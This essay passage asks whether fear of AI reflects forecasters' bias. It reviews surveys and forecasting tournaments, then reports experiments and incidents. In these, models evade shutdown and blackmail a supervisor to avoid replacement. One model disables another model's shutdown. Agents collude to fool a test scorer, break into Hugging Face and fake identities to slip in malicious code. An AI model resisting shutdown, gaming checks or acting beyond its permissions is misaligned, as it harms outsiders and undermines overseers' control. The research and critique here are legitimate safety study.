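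Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular suspicions about people who predict AI. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. For 55 predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor would live, and only 12 of these put the arrival of AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second suspicion is that people always predict AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found more support for this, though they called the evidence weak. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

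Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that knowing about AI doesn't help anyone predict it. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction *relied on* expert authority, so several people, including I. J. Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong supplied a new breakdown by group. The table shows it alongside the median dates that Grace's organization, AI Impacts, calculated from the same collection of predictions in *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

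| Who made the prediction | Median year for human-level AI (predictions since 2000) | Share putting AI 10–25 years ahead | Share putting AI over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

People who work on strong AI seem to expect it much sooner than other people do, as the bias objection would predict. But the groups are small, with only 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else.

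The database also over-represents people who like to announce dates in public. In the 1970s, Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists, most of whom apparently thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. That was a good forecast, but the whole survey seems to be entered in the database as one prediction, just like a single enthusiast's forecast.

Some enthusiasts, including Good, got their dates wrong, so the charge of overestimation has some historical support, at least against those who made public predictions. But overconfidence may not be limited to enthusiasts. In a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong and two colleagues studied five well-known claims about AI, including criticisms by the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle as well as Kurzweil's forecasts. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

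### Who goes into the field

AGI researchers might expect strong AI early because people who expect it early are more likely to become AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes this argument. In an invented example, nine equally well-informed people expect human-level AI in 2030, 2040, 2050 and so on up to 2110, so their median is 2070. If only the three most optimistic are excited enough to work on it, the median within the field is 2040. A journalist who asks only these specialists will get a median thirty years earlier than the whole group's, even though the specialists know no more than the other six.

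Selection bias is one proposed explanation for the measured gap between AGI researchers' predictions and those of other groups. AI Impacts thinks this bias probably exists and could amount to decades. But AGI researchers may also expect AI sooner because they know more about it, because they are wishful thinkers, or because they underestimate how long their own projects will take, as most people do. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, AI Impacts considered what pattern of dates each explanation would produce and found the patterns too similar to tell apart.

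Expertise looks like a better explanation now than it did then. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on AI risk, judges in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that people inside the AI companies have been too optimistic but also "among the most right about recent progress".

The tendency of enthusiasts to go into AI doesn't explain fear of it, because they have no obvious reason to exaggerate its dangers and might well play them down. AI safety probably does attract frightened people, but a list of predicted dates for human-level AI doesn't measure how strong that effect is.

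### Money on both sides

Companies that sell AI have a commercial reason to talk up its power. *The Economist*, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suggested that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". The article was about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks experts, proven forecasters and the public for predictions. LEAP's early results are consistent with this suggestion, since industry leaders expected much faster progress than the panel's experts did. But the leaders also see unreleased systems before anyone else, and this inside knowledge would produce the same gap.

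Warning that a product may kill people is also different from boasting about what it can do. In posts about his resignation, which appear in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jacob Coxon says the fear is "not a marketing stunt". He claims that many executives and senior researchers are more frightened in private than they admit to the press, where they want to sound sensible. If he is right, commercial pressure makes public estimates of the danger too low. Salary can't easily explain his own warning, since he gave up the job, but he could still be sincerely wrong.

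Other insiders still work at the labs. In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research released interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that when the conversation turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. His work may well reduce it, but believing so also makes it easier for him to stay in his job.

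Yampolskiy makes the opposite accusation. He points out that many AI researchers and executives would lose money, funding or status if governments restricted AI, and he compares them to the tobacco representatives who assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. He is more careful in a longer survey of scepticism written with Vemir Ambartsoumean, where they say they can't in good faith judge whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. But they defend their own side by arguing that AI safety research can't be a scheme to collect money, because humanity would be better off having considered the problem even if it proved easy. This is a reason to fund the research, but it doesn't show that being paid has no effect on what the researchers believe.

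The conflicts of interest are real, but the people making these accusations have not measured how much the conflicts change anyone's estimate. Even the direction of the bias is unclear, because an executive gains if customers think he is building something immensely powerful but loses if legislators become frightened enough to stop him. A critic can therefore find a motive whether the executive plays the danger up or down. Critics could test for bias by comparing researchers' estimates before and after they joined a company, or by comparing the estimates of researchers who own shares with those of researchers who don't.

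### Suggested biases among sceptics

Yampolskiy suggests that many AI researchers have "Terminator-aversion". He thinks sensational media coverage has probably led them to equate any mention of AI risk with Hollywood pseudoscience, perhaps without noticing. This reverses the bias objection by attributing the sceptics' confidence to the film. Yampolskiy offers no data for this, but a researcher could test it by sending the same argument to two randomly chosen groups of computer scientists, with a picture of a red-eyed robot at the top of one group's version.

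Survey results suggest that the aversion isn't universal. In an October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Researchers who dismissed the subject as Hollywood nonsense would presumably have given a figure close to zero, if they responded at all.

Yudkowsky uses a broader term, the absurdity heuristic, for the habit of treating a claim as improbable because it sounds absurd. The habit is useful most of the time, since nobody can investigate every report of a perpetual motion machine. But a claim may also sound absurd because nothing like it has happened before, which is true of any new danger. It is hard to explain scepticism about AI this way, because a biased sceptic and a sensible one will often say the same thing. Someone who gives every unprecedented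 event a low probability will usually be right, and people will notice the policy only when it fails.

Yampolskiy also mentions optimism bias, the tendency to think that bad things are less likely to happen to oneself, and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already thinks. Psychologists have studied both, but Yampolskiy is inferring that they apply to AI, and confirmation bias would entrench believers just as firmly. He also borrows the risk researcher Seth Baum's idea that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth, so they may not want to believe in a machine that would make their own abilities look unimpressive. Baum says only that this could be a significant reason for some people.

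According to Yampolskiy's summary, Baum also distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims at better understanding, from politicized scepticism, which has some other purpose. For instance, an industry could fund doubts about superintelligence to avoid regulation, without caring whether the doubts were justified. This possibility gives no reason to think that any particular sceptic is misusing scepticism in this way. Alarm can serve political purposes too, as David Sacks has alleged.

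### What the tournament forecasters got wrong

Forecasts can be scored once their dates have passed, whereas accusations about motives are difficult to score. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasting, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with many smaller events. Some were specialists in these subjects, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with an unusually good record on short-range questions. The rules rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations.

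Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though everyone had an incentive to share their best arguments.

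By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 were about AI progress, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
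| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The experts, who were more worried about extinction, underestimated it by less. This is some evidence against the view that worry about AI comes from overestimating it.

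Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters, so it would be rash to conclude that the experts simply understand technology better. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts also predicted nearly twice as much removal of carbon dioxide from the air as the superforecasters did, and both figures were many times too high. Perhaps specialists of every kind tend to expect rapid progress in their own subject, and progress happened to be rapid in AI.

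Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The same improvements in language models helped with all four AI questions, so those questions aren't separate tests of judgement.

### Why they disagreed about extinction

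After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement more closely with 22 people and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It chose eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven who weren't, so the two groups disagreed more than typical experts and forecasters do. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study, and Carlsmith worked there on the same subject. A critic could reasonably ask whether other specialists would have argued differently.

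The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking to each other. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 percent. By the end, the medians were 20 percent and 0.12 percent. The worried group's median moved further in percentage points, though not always because of the sceptics. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said that policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

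Laziness and misunderstanding don't explain the remaining gap very well. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately. A bias toward strong AI doesn't explain the gap in the obvious way either, because the two groups gave similar forecasts for powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that outperforms people's thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that somebody would build it by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent.

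The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about what would come after strong AI. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. One could still see a bias toward strong AI in the belief that machines will go quickly from matching people to far surpassing them, but that belief is about superintelligence and is only one of the four sources of disagreement.

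The sceptics took the risk seriously. Many of them thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that 1 percent would count as a high risk. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in wellbeing, compared with 40 percent for the worried group.

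Some of the disagreement came from habits of thought that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals after humans reached their continents. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. FRI wonders whether personality matters too. The sceptics tended to meet deadlines and answer emails, which might mean that they were more conscientious, and some early readers of the report guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Nobody gave the participants a personality test, so both ideas are guesses. Both groups said that their views would change if their peers' views changed. FRI thinks they probably trust their peers to have noticed something important, though conformity could also explain it.

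### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from FRI's LEAP survey. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the problems on a very hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, and FRI concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The evidence for this is limited, though, because GPT-5.2 solved only five of 15 problems and, according to a note under the post, earlier models had already solved three between them.

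The panel's spring 2026 forecasts soon had the same problem. The evaluation group METR measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best system would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart at 3.1 hours.

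Superforecasters as a group have become less cautious than they were in 2022. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than experts expect. If AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. Both AGI dates use a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform 90% of professionals at most of their desk work, in every occupation, at a reasonable price.

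If films frighten people by making strong AI seem closer than it is, the public should expect it early, since they presumably know AI more from films than experts do. But the public's median date for reliable eight-hour tasks is 2037, later than either of the other groups. The public is also gloomier, with 42 percent expecting AI to affect the United States positively over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5 percent of experts. *The Terminator* could still have contributed to this gloom, because a film could make a distant AI more frightening without making it seem closer, but people could also be gloomy because of their jobs.

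AI Impacts has a larger sample than LEAP. It has four times surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, most recently in December 2024, and released the latest results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the latest one. The median date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the latest, so the researchers haven't just kept AI twenty years away by moving the date back as time passed.

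The date also depends heavily on the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every *occupation*, the median answer was 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 median for every task. It is hard to see how both could be right. The online essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* considers several explanations for the same gap in an earlier round and finds none fully satisfactory. It suggests that most AI researchers don't have clear and consistent predictions. A writer can make the field look excited or calm by quoting only one of the two dates.

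The dates vary even more in other samples. In October 2026, the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined more loosely than LEAP does. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent thought AGI already existed, 4 percent thought it impossible, and just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who were also divided over whether AI will start improving itself explosively.

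AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was about 18 percent. A quarter of the respondents gave at least 25 percent.

These figures are the best evidence that the worry extends well beyond a few science fiction fans, but they come from a minority of the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and only about a tenth of the recipients replied. Those who gave a figure of 10 percent or more were roughly 4 percent of everyone invited. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true median is lower. In the 2023 round, Stein-Perlman and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to reply. Grace,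 who has led all four rounds, complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event about the danger put the risk at 50.5 percent on average before it began. In the 2023 survey of researchers, the average answer to a similar question was 16.2 percent. Self-selection is an obvious possible reason for the difference, though the audience also answered a slightly different question more than two years later. Selection also affects Palisade's interviews, because Palisade found people through its own contacts, and it admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, but his estimate shouldn't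 be taken as typical of AI researchers. The AI Impacts sample probably has the opposite bias, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws names.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

In the 2022 tournament, the experts' forecasts of AI benchmarks were closer than the superforecasters', and the experts were also more worried about AI. Their better forecasts may be a reason to adopt their estimate of the danger, but that doesn't settle the matter.

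An estimate of catastrophe combines the probability that somebody builds powerful AI with the probability that it causes a catastrophe if they do. Benchmarks test only the first. Dividing the median estimates in FRI's follow-up study gives a rough figure for the second of about 23 percent for the worried group (20 percent divided by 88 percent) and about 0.13 percent for the sceptics (0.12 percent divided by 90 percent). If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming this century, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent. Almost the entire disagreement is about the second probability, on which nobody has a track record.

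Progress in AI does affect the danger. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2090, there are sixty more years in which it could cause a disaster before 2100 and much less time to prepare for it. The sceptics also based their low estimates of extinction partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly. Their mistakes about benchmarks are a fair reason to trust that assumption less, because AI has changed faster than they expected. But software could improve quickly while factories, armies and governments go on changing slowly, and the climate forecasts failed because the world changed more slowly than people expected.

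FRI compared tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the others.

Waiting won't settle the disagreement soon, either. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent over the next 75 years, another puts it at 0.12 percent, and both spread the risk evenly over time. The first would put the chance of getting through the next ten years safely at about 97 percent, and the second at almost 100 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore fit both predictions almost equally well.

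The evidence of bias doesn't favour either side's estimate of the danger. It does count against the popular objection that people who worry about AI expect too much of it. Enthusiasts in the 1960s did expect too much, but in recent years even the more worried forecasters have usually expected too little. Someone can still underestimate AI's abilities while overestimating its dangers. The sceptics in the follow-up study said that seeing real AI systems show dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding being shut down, would do more to change their minds than theory or a better forecasting record.

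## What the behaviour of real AI systems adds

Researchers have since gathered some of the evidence those sceptics asked for, at least about avoiding shutdown. It comes from existing AI systems, so readers can assess it without trusting anyone's forecast of strong AI. The experiments aren't fully independent of the experts' alarm, because many of the people who ran them were already worried, and worried people may design tests that are likely to give worrying results. The incidents of July 2026 are closer to independent evidence, because they happened during tests of hacking skill, when nobody was testing whether the machines would misbehave.

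### Refusing to stop

Palisade Research, the nonprofit that interviewed employees of the AI companies, tested whether AI systems would let people switch them off. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) treats this as the most comprehensive study of the subject so far, but he doubts it reveals much about the risk of catastrophe.

Palisade asked thirteen leading models to solve maths problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

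This is weak evidence of a will to survive. The models had a task, and based on the information they had, the shutdown would only interrupt it. When Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5's rate fell to 0 percent and o3's to 2 percent. Grok 4's rate fell only to 72 percent, and then to 67 percent when Palisade made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with the task. It fell to 2 percent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

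A team at Google DeepMind tried even clearer instructions in the same set-up. Three leading models stopped resisting completely once the instructions explained *how* to shut down, which was to keep requesting problems. They also stopped when the team told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be erased. A survival instinct should have made them resist harder. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested a simpler explanation for the resistance, since the model often treated the sudden shutdown notice as part of the puzzle.

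Elsewhere in the paper, Thorstad mentions his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk but drops it when he asks. GPT-5 and o3 behaved rather like the dog. They carried on when left to themselves but nearly always stopped when told to.

The results give some support to both sides of the debate about Russell's coffee robot. The models got round the script to finish the job, which is also why the robot presses its button. LeCun expected designers to add safeguards when a problem appeared, and a short instruction was enough for two of the three models. Russell worried about the cases that designers forget, and Palisade could write that instruction only because it already knew that the task and the shutdown would conflict.

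Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from these tests. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had carried on, Palisade used only one kind of task, the stubborn resistance came mainly from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the remaining resistance. The point about Grok 4 is the least convincing. Two other models resisted at least 88 percent of the time when nobody had told them not to, and people who use AI at work will often forget to mention shutdown. But he is right that carrying on to solve one more maths problem is very different from endangering humanity.

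### Blackmail and loyalty

In one experiment from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note that models from across the industry sometimes behaved this badly in fictional dilemmas.

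In one version of the experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement system would have the same goals as they had. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail, so the wish to finish a task can't explain all of it. Some wrote that they distrusted the description of the replacement, and some simply claimed that self-preservation was critical. Of all these experiments, this version came closest to Skynet's motive, which is self-preservation. The researchers suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up, but they couldn't tell how much each contributed.

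Researchers disagree about how much these results depend on the wording of the prompts, which often stress the importance of achieving a goal. A Google DeepMind team found that the risk of a model scheming to preserve itself dropped to almost zero when prompts left out such language. According to Fortune (2026), the team also noted that businesses almost never include that language in their prompts.

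Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that her team's experiments had also left out such language. The team, from Berkeley and Santa Cruz, tested whether AI models would protect *other* models. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 percent of trials when the two had a history of friendly dealings.

Rescuing another model doesn't seem to help a model with its own work, so this result doesn't fit the usual argument about instrumental goals. Song and her colleagues offered other explanations, reported in a second Fortune (2026) article. The models may have learned a general aversion to harming others from human writing, or there may be something like solidarity among AI systems. If the first explanation is right, a machine could become harder to switch off because it had learned to be kind, a possibility that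 *The Terminator* doesn't prepare people for.

### What went wrong with talking apes

The most thorough criticism of this kind of experiment comes from Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI for danger. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares these experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Most of its examples are about "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals.

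The ape researchers had some wonderful stories, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she first saw a swan. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped to take his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to the African jungle as an interpreter. When he recorded and analysed all of Nim's sessions, he discovered that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Funding for the research disappeared after Terrace published his findings.

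Summerfield and colleagues find the same faults in research on scheming. One is a reliance on anecdote. Writers often repeat that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep out machines. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website on GPT-4's behalf. Another fault is the lack of proper comparisons. In a study of cheating at chess, researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opposing program, when the model might just have been playing badly. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding about o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of its games.)

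They also think that a sinister cover story can make an ordinary result look frightening. If researchers tell a model to answer as many questions as possible and also to shut itself down, it will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. A model might similarly alternate between two desserts if its instructions favoured one and other information favoured the other, and nobody would call that an existential risk. The blackmail study is open to a related complaint, because according to its own supplementary material, the story put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal.

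The dessert comparison works well against claims about motive. DeepMind's result supports this, since the resistance went away when clearer instructions removed the conflict. The comparison works less well against concern about consequences, because a customer can send back the wrong dessert, but an operator may not be able to correct an AI that wavers about shutting down.

*Lessons from a Chimp* also warns of bias among researchers who study scheming. Most of the papers on scheming come from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects AGI or superintelligence soon. Summerfield and colleagues warn that such people may be prone to read rogue behaviour into ambiguous results, as Washoe's trainers, who raised her like a child, read language into her signs. This criticism is useful because it identifies where bias could enter the research, and its remedies (control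 conditions, stated hypotheses, and counts instead of anecdotes) would work whoever turned out to be right. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they think people should take the risk of rogue AI seriously.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A year later, in July 2026, a real incident added to the evidence from invented offices. AI agents (systems that work through long tasks largely on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills on practice targets and had not asked them to attack anyone else.

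Two employees of the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with instructions to break into a practice program through one particular weakness. A mistake in the test's design made this impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

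The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They then inferred from a paper about the test that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained those answers and fail them for cheating. They spent most of their joint effort on ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding out how the scorer worked. METR looked at 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI had never switched on any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

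Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were carrying out the attack, and concluded, "We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents did.

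Unlike Skynet, the agents showed no hatred of people and often very little interest in their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, so that the others could learn from the result. One of them noted, "Sacrifice rational". Zador and LeCun may therefore be right that AI has no survival instinct, but the lack of one would not have protected Hugging Face. The agents needed only an ordinary goal and the ability to see that other people's computers might help them achieve it. This behaviour is much closer to the argument from instrumental goals than to the film.

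People did stop the attack, so it was not a full loss of control. Most of the agents ended their runs suddenly on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. But OpenAI's first attempt at correction had failed. It had noticed trouble in the same system on July 4 and 5, paused some of its tests, and wiped the place where agents were leaving messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and a day later the new agents were communicating again. OpenAI has also said that agents compromised more of its own systems after July 13.

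METR acknowledges most of the weaknesses in its account. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove confidential details from the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 percent of the attackers were copies of that model. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. A researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain some of the agents' cooperation.

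Summerfield and colleagues would warn that METR inferred the agents' motives largely from what the agents wrote while reasoning, which can be a poor guide to what produced a model's behaviour. In one experiment, models that had used a hint to answer a question mentioned it only 20 to 30 percent of the time. But the agents' actions also support METR's conclusion. They spent days building tools to fool the scorer and assigning one another jobs for the same purpose, which would be a strange way to pursue some other goal.

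### The British test runs

AISI, the institute whose researchers had written about the chimpanzees, had its own incident the same month. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a system on which it was testing the hacking skills of seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorized actions aimed at real people and organizations.

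In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the human reviewer who had to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code. Scientific American also reports that AISI found no evidence that the agents had harmed anyone. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert.

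Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. By subtraction, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did not misbehave in their 44 runs. These percentages are less reliable than they look because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

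The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible within its limits. That mistake can't fully explain the misbehaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

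The complaint about contrived scenarios mostly doesn't apply to the two July incidents, because nobody made up a story, such as one involving an affair, to see what the model would do. AISI also reported how many runs went as planned, which was the great majority, and so avoided relying on anecdotes, as its own researchers had criticized others for doing. It didn't compare agents given possible tasks with agents given impossible ones under otherwise identical conditions, which those researchers would probably ask for next. Until somebody does, it will be hard to say how much of the behaviour was due to the models and how much to badly designed tests.

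Bias is also a weaker objection to these incidents than to the experiments. METR and Redwood Research worry about AI, and their concerns may have affected what they chose to emphasize. But they did not cause the break-in, and Hugging Face would have had to deal with it whatever either group believed. AISI found its incident because an ordinary security alarm went off.

AISI is still unsure whether the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. Its evidence so far is mixed, and the agents may at times have thought they were in a fictional exercise. If so, they were less deceitful than they appear. But the people they dealt with were real, and a machine may be dangerous precisely because it can't tell a test from the real world.

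### Machines that learned from stories

Anthropic has proposed an explanation for the blackmail that reverses the bias objection. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company now attributes Claude's behaviour mainly to training on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, including a century of stories about machines that turn on their makers. When Claude was given a scene in which engineers were about to switch off an AI, it may have continued the scene as a novelist would.

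To correct this, Anthropic wrote new stories in which AI characters in similar situations behave well and explain why. The Next Web (2026) reports the company's claim that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the old stories caused the blackmail, because good examples might improve a model's behaviour whatever the cause. A better test would be to train two models, identical except that one sees no stories about evil AI, and put both in the fictional office. A model that does well on the blackmail test may also still behave badly in other situations. Two months after the article appeared, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created false identities in the British tests.

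If Anthropic is right about the cause, the blackmail gives less support to the theory of instrumental goals, because the model only needed to recognize the plot, not work out that staying switched on would be useful. A researcher who presents the experiment as proof that any intelligent system will defend itself overstates the result. Anthropic's explanation would also give some reason for optimism, since developers can control training data more easily than they can change the logic of goals.

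Summerfield and colleagues make a similar point by comparing a language model to an actor. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly may be willing to shoot people on stage, but that is no evidence of how he will behave offstage. A language model can also play many characters, so researchers should expect villainous behaviour when they give it a villain's part.

Comparing the model to an actor is less comforting when the model has access to real email accounts or computer systems. The Next Web objects that an AI only playing an evil AI is not very far from being one, and for the victim that is correct. An employee whose secrets a model reveals is harmed whether or not the model copied the behaviour from a novel. Imitation also makes it hard to predict when the behaviour will occur, since almost any situation resembles some story.

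If models do imitate film villains, fiction could be contributing to the danger as well as to people's fears. Many people may fear AI because of films, as the objection says, and those films could still have made AI systems behave worse.

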